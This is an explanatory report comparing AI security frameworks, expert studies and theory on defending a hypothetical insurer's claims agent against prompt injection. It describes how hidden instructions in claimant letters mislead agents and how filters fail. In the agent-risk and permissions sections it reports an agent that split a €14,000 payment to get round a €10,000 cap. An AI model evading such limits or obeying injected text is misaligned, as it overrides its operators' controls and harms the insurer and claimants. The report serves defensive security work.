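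These are fair points, but dropping the priorities would mainly hurt organisations with small security teams. NIST accepts that a ranking helps people with limited resources decide what to do first, and 106 unranked outcomes are a lot to work through. Another of its four options seems better for a deployer like the insurer. It would replace the priority with a rating of how much AI changes each subcategory, from minimal to substantial. A company that already has a security programme mostly needs to know where that programme falls short for AI, and this rating would show it directly.

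NIST also plans to reword the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft uses throughout where AI makes no material difference. For example, encrypting a stored model is no different from encrypting any other stored data. Commenters complained that nobody agrees on what the standard practices are, and some feared that the phrase hid real differences. NIST prefers "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", which is clumsier but more honest because it means only that the drafters found none. Under either wording, the insurer should apply its ordinary control and make sure that it also covers the AI system.

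NIST has not published a second draft, and its project web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" in November 2026. Further sessions in May covered agents and better formats than the draft's long printed tables, so the next version may look quite different. The insurer can use the December 2025 text as a checklist now, but building a reporting system around its numbering of priorities would be unwise.

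### Catalogues of controls

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is the best-known catalogue. Its fifth revision, first issued in 2020, has more than a thousand controls and control enhancements in 20 families, such as access control, incident response and supply chain risk. US federal agencies have to use it for their own systems, and anyone else may. A typical control has a short requirement followed by a discussion of how to apply it. Some requirements have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. Since no organisation needs everything in the catalogue, NIST has also selected three baseline sets of controls, for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact.

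A control overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. As NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains, the people who write an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in the blanks. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes overlays for five use cases:

| Use case | Where it would apply at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant | The public chatbot and the staff assistant |
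| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | A model that scores claims for fraud, if the insurer adopts one |
| Using a single AI agent | The claims agent |
| Using several AI agents together | The claims agent, if the insurer later splits its work among several agents |
| Security controls for AI developers | The model provider, and the insurer's own developers in part |

The insurer cannot use most of this yet. When NIST introduced the project in 2025, it hoped to release the first overlay for comment early in its 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it instead released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay and moved the public draft to between April and June (NIST, 2026). That outline was still the most recent text on the project page, which NIST last updated on 20 October. NIST plans to release the agent overlay last and intends to finish the whole series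 in 2027 "pending available resources", so the insurer should not wait for the agent overlay before limiting what the claims agent can do.

The outline shows what an overlay will contain. It assumes that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline of nearly 300 controls and enhancements. It covers 11 sample controls, six of which are not in that baseline. The drafters did not change the wording of any requirement. They added discussion to all 11 and filled in a blank in one, so that organisations would repeat vulnerability scanning whenever a model or its data pipeline changes significantly. In the discussion of impact analysis, for example, they warn that a minor change of settings can substantially alter a predictive model's behaviour, so a review of the change should look at behaviour as well as security. So far, the overlays mostly explain how existing controls apply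 to AI.

For a company outside government, the hard part of using the overlays is meeting the baseline they assume. An insurer that has never worked with SP 800-53, for example, would need to do a lot of work to meet it. NIST asked for comments on that assumption and plans to revisit it. It has also told organisations that they may use as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as suit them, and most private companies will probably use them selectively.

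Organisations should borrow sample controls with some care. One sample control is to check incoming data for system commands, much as security software spots SQL injection. This is reasonable for a predictive model that reads sensor data, but it would help the claims agent much less, because a prompt injection in a letter consists of ordinary sentences.

The overlays link each control to the attacks it addresses, using the identifiers in NIST's classification of attacks. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the March 2025 edition of that classification, which focuses on attacks on AI agents and indexes them separately. Comments are open until 18 December. The 2025 edition remains the final version for now, but a team starting a threat assessment for an agent would benefit from reading both.

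### Risk management and certifiable standards

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, covers harm to individuals, organisations and society from AI systems of any kind. Security is one of several qualities it associates with trustworthy AI, along with fairness, privacy and reliability. The framework divides the work into four functions: setting up responsibilities and a culture of managing risk (Govern), establishing what a system is for and whom it could affect (Map), testing and tracking the risks (Measure), and deciding what to do about them (Manage). For cybersecurity, it refers organisations to NIST's other frameworks. The insurer would use it to ask whether the claims agent treats claimants fairly, which a security framework would leave out.

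NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the framework as voluntary and under revision. According to a notice added to *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), this is partly because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. None of these topics concerns the security of a deployer's systems, but a company that uses the framework for its wider AI policy may want to keep a copy of the 2023 text. In April 2026 NIST also published a concept note for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure.

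The two main international standards in this area come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 describes an information security management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation manages its security. The organisation must define the scope of the system, assess its risks, decide how to treat them, audit itself, and have its top management review the results. An annex lists 93 controls, and the organisation records whether each one applies, and why, in a statement of applicability.

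ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, follows the same pattern for AI and is meant for organisations that provide or use AI systems. Its annex has 38 controls on matters such as data quality, information for users and relations with suppliers. The standard also requires an assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals and society. Because the two standards share a structure, the insurer could run one management system for both, with the same internal audits and management reviews.

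Organisations can be certified against both standards. An accredited auditor examines the management system, and the certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. It covers only the scope the organisation chose, so buyers should check what that includes. An insurer could hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for its data centre that excludes the claims agent. Even if the agent is in scope, the auditor mainly checks that the insurer has assessed the risk, chosen a treatment and followed it, so two insurers that accept very different levels of risk can both pass. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme also issues certificates, but for a short list of basic technical controls.

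### Guidance from governments and their security agencies

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design and development to deployment, maintenance and disposal. The principles include designing for security, tracking assets, securing the supply chain, documenting data and prompts, testing, and monitoring the system's behaviour. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. This gave the principles a status outside the UK, but following them is still voluntary.

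The code is more precise than most guidance about who must do what. It distinguishes developers, who create or adapt an AI system, from system operators, who deploy one in their own organisation, and data custodians, who control the data. Each provision names the roles it applies to and separates what they "shall" do from what they "should" do. The insurer is a system operator for all three of its systems and also a developer of the claims agent. It could therefore list its duties from the code fairly quickly, whereas with NIST's profile it would have to work out for each row whether it or a supplier is responsible for the task.

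*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the six cyber agencies issued in spring 2026, covers only agents and sorts their risks into five groups. Privilege risks come from agents having too much access. Design and configuration risks come from mistakes made before an agent goes live. Behavioural risks come from an agent pursuing its goal in ways nobody intended. Structural risks arise when agents, tools and other systems depend on one another, so that one failure spreads. Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct why an agent acted. The €14,000 claim that the agent paid in two parts is a behavioural risk, and also an accountability risk if the logs record two ordinary payments and no reason for the split.

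The guidance is voluntary, and organisations cannot be certified against it. It covers only AI agents, so it gives advice on them that the general frameworks lack, but an insurer that uses no agents could ignore it. In October 2026, three US agencies published practices for agent incidents. These are for an even narrower audience, mainly organisations that train or evaluate agents, although National Law Review notes that deployers can apply them too.

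### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the only binding law on AI security among these documents. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, security measures should address several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not name prompt injection, but it can be read as covering it under inputs designed to make a model err. Companies that breach their duties for high-risk systems risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

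The EU AI Act's requirements for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. Companies should plan for these dates and confirm them in the consolidated text of the Act.

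Whether Article 15 applies to the insurer depends on what its systems are for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not handling claims. Article 15 therefore probably doesn't cover the claims agent, even though it is the greatest security risk of the three systems, but it would cover a modest model that helps to price health policies.

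If the insurer built a high-risk system, it could not leave compliance to the company that hosts the model. Under the Act, anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name counts as its provider, even if they only use it themselves. The insurer would therefore have the duties of both provider and deployer.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Force | Addressed to |
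|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Final (2024) | Voluntary | Organisations of any size or sector |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile, now Cyber SI Profile | Preliminary draft (December 2025), under revision | Voluntary | Organisations that use, build or face AI |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Final, fifth revision | Binding on US federal agencies, otherwise voluntary | Owners of information systems |
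| NIST control overlays for AI | Outline of one overlay (January 2026) | Voluntary | Users and developers of AI systems |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Final (2023), under revision | Voluntary | Organisations that design, build or use AI |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Final (2022 edition) | Voluntary, certifiable | Any organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Final (2023) | Voluntary, certifiable | Organisations that provide or use AI |
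| UK code of practice and ETSI EN 304 223 | Final | Voluntary | Developers, system operators and data custodians |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Final (spring 2026) | Voluntary | Developers, vendors and operators of agents |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | In force, with duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Binding | Mainly providers of high-risk systems |

### Limiting the claims agent, document by document

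One of the insurer's most pressing problems is how to limit what the claims agent may do. All of these documents address it in some way, but with very different kinds of answers.

Under PR.AA-05, the relevant subcategory of the Cybersecurity Framework, an organisation sets out access permissions in a policy, enforces and reviews them, and follows least privilege and separation of duties. Separation of duties means that no single person or system controls every step of a sensitive process. The insurer's agent currently reads a claim, assesses it and approves the payment, and few insurers would let one employee do all three for a large sum. The agent's design therefore conflicts with PR.AA-05, even though that outcome was written with people in mind.

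In the profile, Megas and colleagues recommend giving AI systems permissions and authorisation policies separate from those of other users and devices, and granting agents only what their role requires. The subcategory covering this has priority 1 under both Secure and Thwart. A neighbouring one, also priority 1 under Secure, calls for each AI system to have its own traceable identity. If the insurer follows this, the claims agent can no longer share a key to the payment system with two other programs. Under Defend, the draft adds regular reviews of security agents' privileges, as for any other powerful account, and the insurer could reasonably do the same for an agent that pays claims.

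The controls in SP 800-53 are closer to something a developer can build. The profile links PR.AA-05 to 12 of them, including AC-03 on enforcing access rules, AC-05 on separation of duties and AC-06 on least privilege. One enhancement of AC-03 requires two people to approve any action that the organisation designates as sensitive. The insurer could designate payments above a certain sum, and the payment system would then block them until two people approved, regardless of the agent's output.

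The predictive AI outline includes AC-06 (least privilege), and its discussion of the control mentions agents explicitly. NIST extends the control to "non-human identities", recommends that pipelines and services not share identities, and restricts service accounts to specific datasets. For the claims agent, this would mean an account that can open only the claim it is working on. However, the advice was written for predictive models and doesn't cover actions such as payments. Guidance on those will have to come from the agent overlay.

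The management standards give the insurer a procedure. ISO/IEC 27001 has a control on restricting and managing privileged access, and ISO/IEC 42001 has one on keeping an AI system to its documented intended use. The insurer would have to write down what the agent is for, name someone who owns the risk, and record why it accepts the remaining risk. An auditor could object if the agent approved a type of claim that the documents exclude. The auditor would have much less ground to object to a limit of €100,000 instead of €10,000 if the insurer had followed its own process in setting it. Under its Manage function, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework adds that somebody should have the means and the responsibility to switch off a system that departs from its intended use.

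The government guidance is the most direct, but it is not entirely consistent. Under the UK code, an AI system that interacts with other systems should have only the permissions it needs to function, and the organisation should assess the risk of granting them. The insurer could satisfy this and still let the agent pay claims, because paying claims is its function. The six agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks probably rules that out, and so does the rule that David C passes on, which ties the agent's privileges to the claimant's. The code limits permissions to what the task requires, so a broad definition of the task can justify almost any permission. Limiting them to what the person who wrote the input is allowed to do prevents this, but it also removes most of the reasons for building such an agent.

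Even where Article 15 applies, it adds little, because it sets a general standard of security and does not list permissions. For an EU insurer, the more relevant legal duty comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which is not specific to AI. Since January 2025, it has required banks, insurers and other financial companies to limit access to their systems and data to what legitimate and approved functions need. This duty covers the claims agent as it does any other software with a login.

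None of these documents contains a figure for the payment cap, so the insurer has to choose one based on its own risk appetite and decide what the cap applies to. A €10,000 limit on each payment is compatible with least privilege as most of these documents describe it, but the agent got round it by paying €14,000 in two parts. A limit on the total paid for each claim, enforced in the payment system, would have stopped the second payment.

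## Expert judgement and comparisons of the frameworks

Most of the frameworks agree that the claims agent should have few permissions and its own identity. This advice comes mainly from agreement among experienced people, not from comparing organisations that followed it with organisations that didn't. Practitioners' votes make up three-quarters of OWASP's threat ranking, committees of national delegates negotiate ISO and IEC standards, and NIST drafts its Cyber AI Profile with anyone who wants to take part.

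### How NIST drafts the Cyber AI Profile

NIST began by asking for comments on a concept paper. At a first workshop in April 2025, NIST (2025) reported that commenters wanted it to extend existing frameworks to AI rather than create new ones. By NIST's account, participants agreed to start from the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST published the preliminary draft in December 2025, held a second workshop on 14 January 2026 and took written comments until 30 January. NIST (2026) scheduled three online working sessions for the spring, with up to 500 participants each. It also runs a community of interest that sends members updates and invitations.

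Participants at the January workshop broadly supported the draft. According to NIST, they thought it filled a gap and was on track to give different industries a common vocabulary for AI, but they wanted more examples about agents, worked use cases and a format that readers can filter. They had no settled answer to who should be accountable for the security of an AI system, and they described testing such systems as a common difficulty. The thin coverage of agents matters most for the insurer, and people had already raised the subject by April 2025, when NIST listed it among their concerns, eight months before the draft.

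Participants also wanted help with implementation, especially for smaller organisations, but asked NIST to avoid guidelines so specific that they would soon be out of date. These requests conflict, though less for some controls than for others. Advice on wording a system prompt may be useless after the next model release, but a limit on the total paid for each claim, enforced in the payment system, doesn't depend on the model, so NIST could be specific about it with little risk.

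Some commenters wanted a narrower document. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Hacking Policy Council, whose members include companies that test AI systems, asked NIST to separate cybersecurity risks from wider concerns such as bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). This would make the profile clearer, but it could leave out the case in which the claims agent misreads a surveyor's report and orders a full payment. The insurer would then need to address that risk elsewhere.

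An open process has its own biases, because participants choose to take part and some of them sell security products or advice. At the January workshop, online attendance was limited to the morning, according to UMBC's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework for AI Workshop, register by Friday Jan. 9*, so only people who could travel could join the detailed discussion of the draft. NIST's account lists themes but not how many participants raised each one, so a reader cannot tell whether a view came from a few people or most of the room.

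### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, researchers question experts separately, show them the group's anonymous answers and let them revise their own, which reduces the influence of high-status or outspoken participants. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks with 272 experts from 37 countries. In September 2025 the experts rated the risks and could explain their ratings. In October and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous comments, and could change their answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 103 said they had expertise in attacks on AI systems.

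The experts used five-point scales to rate who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent were on the median itself (one of their supplements gives 50 per cent). For example, if 20 experts rated deployers' responsibility for a risk and the median was 4, consensus required at least 18 answers of 3, 4 or 5, including at least 13 of exactly 4.

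The five risks that the experts considered most severe included a category that combines weapons with cyberattacks using AI, but not attacks on AI systems. The severity ratings are of limited use to a single company because Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. A financial loss between $10,000 and $1 million is "minor" on this scale, and the insurer's wrongful payment of €40,000 would fall in that range. The ratings by industry are more relevant, since the experts considered finance and insurance highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, fraud and system failures.

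In the written comments, one expert explained that they expected the number of targets to grow faster than the defences. They thought measures such as signed components, strong isolation and practised incident response would make the worst events rarer, but substantial incidents would stay common because more organisations would be using AI. Another expert thought that only safeguards outside the model can help, and that these make errors too.

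The experts gave the highest responsibility ratings to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Many argued that developers make the design decisions and can prevent harm before it spreads. Deployers got moderate to high ratings for many risks. One dissenting expert called it "wrong-headed" to hold model developers responsible for security, arguing that the vulnerability is in the whole system and that no system can be expected to secure itself. Another expert, writing about privacy from experience at a deployer, listed what the deployer controls, including which supplier it uses, what data it sends and how long it keeps the logs.

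The dissenters have the better argument about the claims agent, because the provider can make its model harder to fool but only the insurer decides whether the model can approve a payment. The majority is right about a backdoor in the model, since the insurer has almost no way to find one. Saeri and colleagues asked for a single rating that combined who is able to act, who ought to act and whose failure lets the harm happen, and these can be different organisations. They also attribute most of the disagreement about responsibility to differences in values, which more data would not settle.

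Their sample probably leans towards people who worry about AI. Some experts nominated themselves, only 163 of the 826 with trackable invitations completed the survey, and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. More importantly for a security strategy, the researchers did not ask which measures work. When they asked how severe each risk would be if organisations and governments made "pragmatic" efforts, the average estimated chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21 to 12 per cent. They did not define those efforts, so the drop shows that experts expect reasonable precautions to help, but not which ones or by how much.

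### Comparing the documents line by line

Researchers can also check the frameworks for gaps, as Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) did for government bodies in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*. They drew ten causes of failure from a structured literature review, keeping only those that they could document, that were specific to AI and that they could trace to how an institution works. They then searched five frameworks for provisions on each cause. One of the five was COBIT, a framework for governing an organisation's IT from the professional association ISACA. They rated coverage "Full" where they found explicit controls or lines of accountability, "Partial" where they found general guidance that the organisation must adapt considerably, and "None" where they found nothing relevant.

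| Cause of failure | NIST Cybersecurity Framework | ISO/IEC 27001 | COBIT | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff adopt AI faster than rules change | None | None | None | Partial | None |
| No unit is accountable for staff use of AI | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| No purchasing policy for AI | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial |
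| Too few security staff | Partial | None | None | None | None |
| Too many alerts | None | None | None | None | None |
| Exposure through suppliers | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Shadow AI | None | None | None | None | None |
| Data sent to other jurisdictions | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Decisions nobody can explain | None | None | None | Full | Full |
| Staff know too little about AI | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

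Of the 50 ratings, 6 are Full, 23 Partial and 21 None. Every rating for shadow AI and excessive alerts is None. Salahuddin and colleagues attribute the gap on shadow AI to the assumption that new tools go through an approval process. A tool that an employee opens in a browser is never entered in the asset register, so the controls that depend on the register don't apply to it.

They call the first cause in the table "speed asymmetry" and think it makes all the others worse. An employee can adopt a tool in minutes, while an institution takes months or years to change its rules. NIST, for example, was still holding sessions on how to revise the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile a year after the first workshop on it. Public bodies have extra constraints, such as fixed budget cycles and duties to parliament, but a private insurer also writes internal policies more slowly than its staff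 sign up for chatbots. The insurer should therefore not wait for a framework to cover shadow AI. Salahuddin and colleagues recommend an approved-use policy, staff education, a way for staff to report the tools they use, and technical controls that make unapproved use visible.

Their individual ratings are less reliable than the general finding. They gave all five frameworks a Partial for accountability because each covers the subject in general terms, yet in their conclusion they list accountability among the unaddressed problems. If general coverage earns a Partial, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework could also have received one for shadow AI, since its outcomes include inventories of software and supplier services. They credit the AI Risk Management Framework with an "Explain function", which it does not have. They also justify its Partial for speed with the identifier GV.OC-04, which belongs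 to the Cybersecurity Framework. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, made without a formal coding process.

Two people could rate the documents separately as a simple check. If both assigned the three labels at random in the proportions above, they would agree on about 0.12² + 0.46² + 0.42², or 40 per cent, of the cells. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Two raters who agreed on 35 of the 50 cells would have a kappa of (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Without such a check, a reader cannot know how many ratings would stay the same with a different rater.

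In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) matched the principles, roles, ideas of risk, controls and types of evidence in ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act, but did not score the frameworks. All three cover an AI system's whole life cycle and call for risk management, documentation, human oversight and attention to suppliers. An organisation could therefore keep one set of records for all three.

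Dhiman's more useful finding is that the three documents cannot be matched in legal force or in what they apply to. The Act applies to a particular AI system, the NIST framework to the work of managing risk, and the ISO standard to the organisation's management system. An ISO certificate therefore does not show that a particular system meets the Act. Companies will be able to presume that they meet the Act's requirements if they follow the harmonised European standards it provides for, once these exist.

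Third, the documents define risk differently. Under the Act, a system is high-risk largely because its intended use is on a list, whereas an organisation using the NIST framework assesses the system in its setting. The insurer could therefore get opposite answers. Its model for pricing health policies is on the Act's list but fairly harmless, while its claims agent is probably not on the list but could be rated risky under the NIST framework. Dhiman recommends recording the two results separately and never letting a favourable internal assessment override the legal classification.

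Dhiman also concludes that all three documents cover agents only partly, which agrees with what participants told NIST. The analysis has a single author, and nobody has yet tested the resulting scheme in an organisation.

### Raters who propose their own framework

Salahuddin and colleagues end by proposing their own five-layer framework, and Dhiman proposes a "unified taxonomy". Chang and colleagues at Cisco made "unified integration" a row in their comparison table, and their own framework got a "yes" on every row. This pattern doesn't prove bad faith, because researchers have to show that something is missing before they offer something new. But authors who choose the rows can choose the qualities that their new framework was built to have.

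Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, tried to remove the assessor's influence on the result. They argue that different assessors can interpret the same evidence differently, and they rate the NIST AI framework "High" for dependence on the assessor and their own "Low". In their method, an assessor inspects specified files, such as a list of software components, and scores each control from 0 to 3 using a written rubric. Fixed rules then convert the scores into a feasibility level from 0 to 3 for each attack technique in ATLAS, so the same scores always produce the same levels.

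Repeatable results can still be wrong, because they depend on judgements people made earlier, when they wrote the rubric and decided which controls count against which attack. Huang and colleagues tried the method on five open-source AI projects, raised selected controls to the top score and ran it again. A summary index of risk fell from 198 to 184 in one project and from 324 to 266 in another. They had already proved that stronger controls can never raise a feasibility level, so the index could only fall or stay the same. They did not attack the projects to see whether break-ins became harder, and they make no claim about how often attacks occur.

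The same limit applies to every comparison of texts. The Full ratings for supplier risk show that the provisions exist, but an insurer that follows them might still install a corrupted connector. Conversely, a company may keep customer letters out of unapproved chatbots with an ordinary web filter, even if no framework mentions shadow AI. A larger comparison would have the same limit. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) mentions a related resource that analyses how more than 1,000 laws, standards and policies cover AI risks. That resource can help an organisation find subjects it has forgotten, which is the best use of all these tables.

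### When agreement among experts is enough

Expert judgement still has advantages. It is fast. Saeri and colleagues collected three rounds of answers in three months, while a study of actual losses might need years of incidents. Experts also know about failures that their employers never made public. Some questions have nothing to measure, such as which vocabulary to share or which duties belong to the developer and which to the deployer, and the answers work because people agree on them.

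Agreement is also good evidence where experts can explain why a control works. If the claims agent has no permission to delete records, a hidden instruction cannot make it delete them through its own account, whichever model it runs on. The insurer does not need a trial before removing that permission. But a thousand comments from people who read the same guidance are not independent observations, and experience with earlier systems is a poor guide to how often a new attack succeeds. Experts can warn the insurer that its agent will sometimes obey an instruction hidden in a letter, but they cannot know whether it will obey 2 per cent or 40 per cent of them.

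## Theoretical results on defences and on spending

Theory can help determine whether any defence could guarantee that the claims agent never obeys a hidden instruction, and how much an organisation should pay for a defence that only makes this rarer. It too cannot predict how often the agent will obey one.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is possible because a language model reads instructions and data as one stream. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to prove from four premises that nothing inside such a model can guarantee that the two stay separate. Some of the premises are much better supported than others.

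One premise is that the model represents a word the same way whoever wrote it. The model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and "pay" gets the same embedding in the insurer's instructions as in a claimant's letter. Standard models are designed this way, so the premise needs no experimental confirmation. The software also records each token's position and puts markers around the letter, but position does not show who wrote a token, and an attacker can sometimes type the markers too.

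The model might still work out the author from context, so Pant and colleagues also assume that its internal numbers for trusted and untrusted text overlap. If they do, even the best possible guesser will sometimes mistake one for the other. When both kinds of text are equally common, its error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that do not overlap. With a TV of 0.9, the best guesser is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The formula is a standard theorem, but the overlap has to be measured, and Pant and colleagues tested for it on only one small model. Their statistic shows how different two groups of texts are, but groups can differ only slightly without overlapping, so this is the weakest premise. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) has more direct evidence that models confuse authors. When the style of a text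 conflicts with the markers around it, the model's internal representation of who is speaking follows the style.

The other two premises are hard to dispute. The model computes its next action from numbers that depend partly on the letter, and an agent that ignored the letter could not assess the claim. An attacker can word the same instruction in endless ways, but training covers a finite number of them, so good behaviour on the wordings in training does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

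Training alone therefore cannot guarantee that the model will resist every wording. A model could in principle resist them all, though its developers could not prove it, so Pant and colleagues' conclusion that the model must fail on some wording does not follow. Their definition of security also only requires the model to act the same way however someone encodes a request, so a model that obeyed every hidden instruction, in any wording, would count as secure.

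Experiments had suggested the same thing before the proof. None of the nine models tested for *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two, and neither careful prompting nor further training produced a model that was both reliable at it and useful. Researchers have since begun to change the design of the models. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a model that rotates the embeddings of data, so that "pay" in a letter has a different embedding from "pay" in an instruction. The model in *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) reads the system prompt and the user's text as separate streams, and fewer attacks succeeded against it on nearly every test set, even without training on attacks. Pant and colleagues believe that their theorem does not apply to ASIDE. ASIDE probably makes attacks less likely to succeed but cannot guarantee that they fail, because the letter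 still influences the model's action. An insurer that rents a hosted model cannot make such changes to it.

### Letters that lie and filters that rewrite

Even a model that always knew who wrote each word could make mistakes, because letters can contain lies. Suppose a letter states that the insurer's surveyor has approved a repair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, compare two situations that look identical to an agent, one where such a statement is true and one where an attacker made it up. The agent pays with the same probability *q* in both, so it wrongly pays the attacker with probability *q* and wrongly refuses the honest claimant with probability 1 − *q*. The two error rates add up to 1, so the agent can lower one only by raising the other.

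Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that such pairs of situations always exist, since the agent may be able to check the statement. The claims agent can check it if it has access to the surveyor's own report. Without that report, an employee would be no better able to check the statement than the agent. The insurer also can't solve the problem by forbidding the agent to act on anything in a letter. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, such a ban may be too strict for many tasks, because agents are useful partly for acting on new information. A claimant who writes "please use my new bank account" is giving information and an instruction at once.

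Some defences put a filter in front of the model to rewrite dangerous inputs as harmless ones. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a filter cannot have three properties at once: it leaves every safe input unchanged, it makes every input safe, and it rewrites similar inputs in similar ways. The paper gives each input a danger score and calls the input safe if its score is below a threshold. Suppose a series of safe inputs gets closer and closer to an input whose score is exactly at the threshold. The filter leaves each safe input unchanged, and because it must treat similar inputs similarly, it also leaves the input at the threshold unchanged, although that input is not safe. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem, but the theorem matters little in practice. It does not apply to a filter that rejects suspicious inputs, because such a filter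 can accept one input and reject a nearly identical one. Nor does it apply to training, checks on the model's output or human review.

A defence can be worth having without a guarantee, and training has made failures much rarer. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that fewer than 1 per cent of attacks reused from a public hacking contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The paper's own attacker, a team of cooperating AI agents, still got past the most robust models tested. The risk also grows with repeated attempts. If 30 malicious letters a year each had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 per cent. The insurer can probably accept that if a success costs €5,000, but not if it exposes every customer's medical file. Google has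 made its Gemini models better at ignoring injected instructions, but it also uses fixed rules outside the model, such as asking the user to confirm an action (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

### Enforcing rules outside the model

The NCSC advises developers to think of a language model as a "confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone without authority can trick into using its own. Developers who accept this use out-of-model controls, which put the important rules in ordinary software around the model, where the model's output cannot change them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard from the 1970s to AI agents, under which such software must check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to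 verify.

A cap on payments is a simple out-of-model control, but it treats an honest request and an injected one alike. Two newer designs, CaMeL and FIDES, also track where data came from. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed CaMeL in 2025, building on an idea of Simon Willison's, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain it in *CaMeLoT*. Suppose an employee asks a claims agent built this way to settle a claim:

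1. A planning model sees the employee's request but not the claimant's letter. It writes a short program that reads the letter, extracts the amount and the account number, compares the amount with the surveyor's estimate and makes the payment.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the letter and returns the amount and the account number.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it.
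4. Before the payment, a policy written as code checks these records. For example, it might block a payment to an account number that came from the letter and not from the customer's file.

A hidden instruction in the letter to delete the claim file has no effect, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model cannot add one. The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number. Separating the two models does not prevent that, so CaMeL also needs the records and the policy.

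*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design in which the planning model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it, and combined data takes the stricter labels. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The software applies two main rules. The agent may take an action with consequences only if untrusted data did not influence the choice, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

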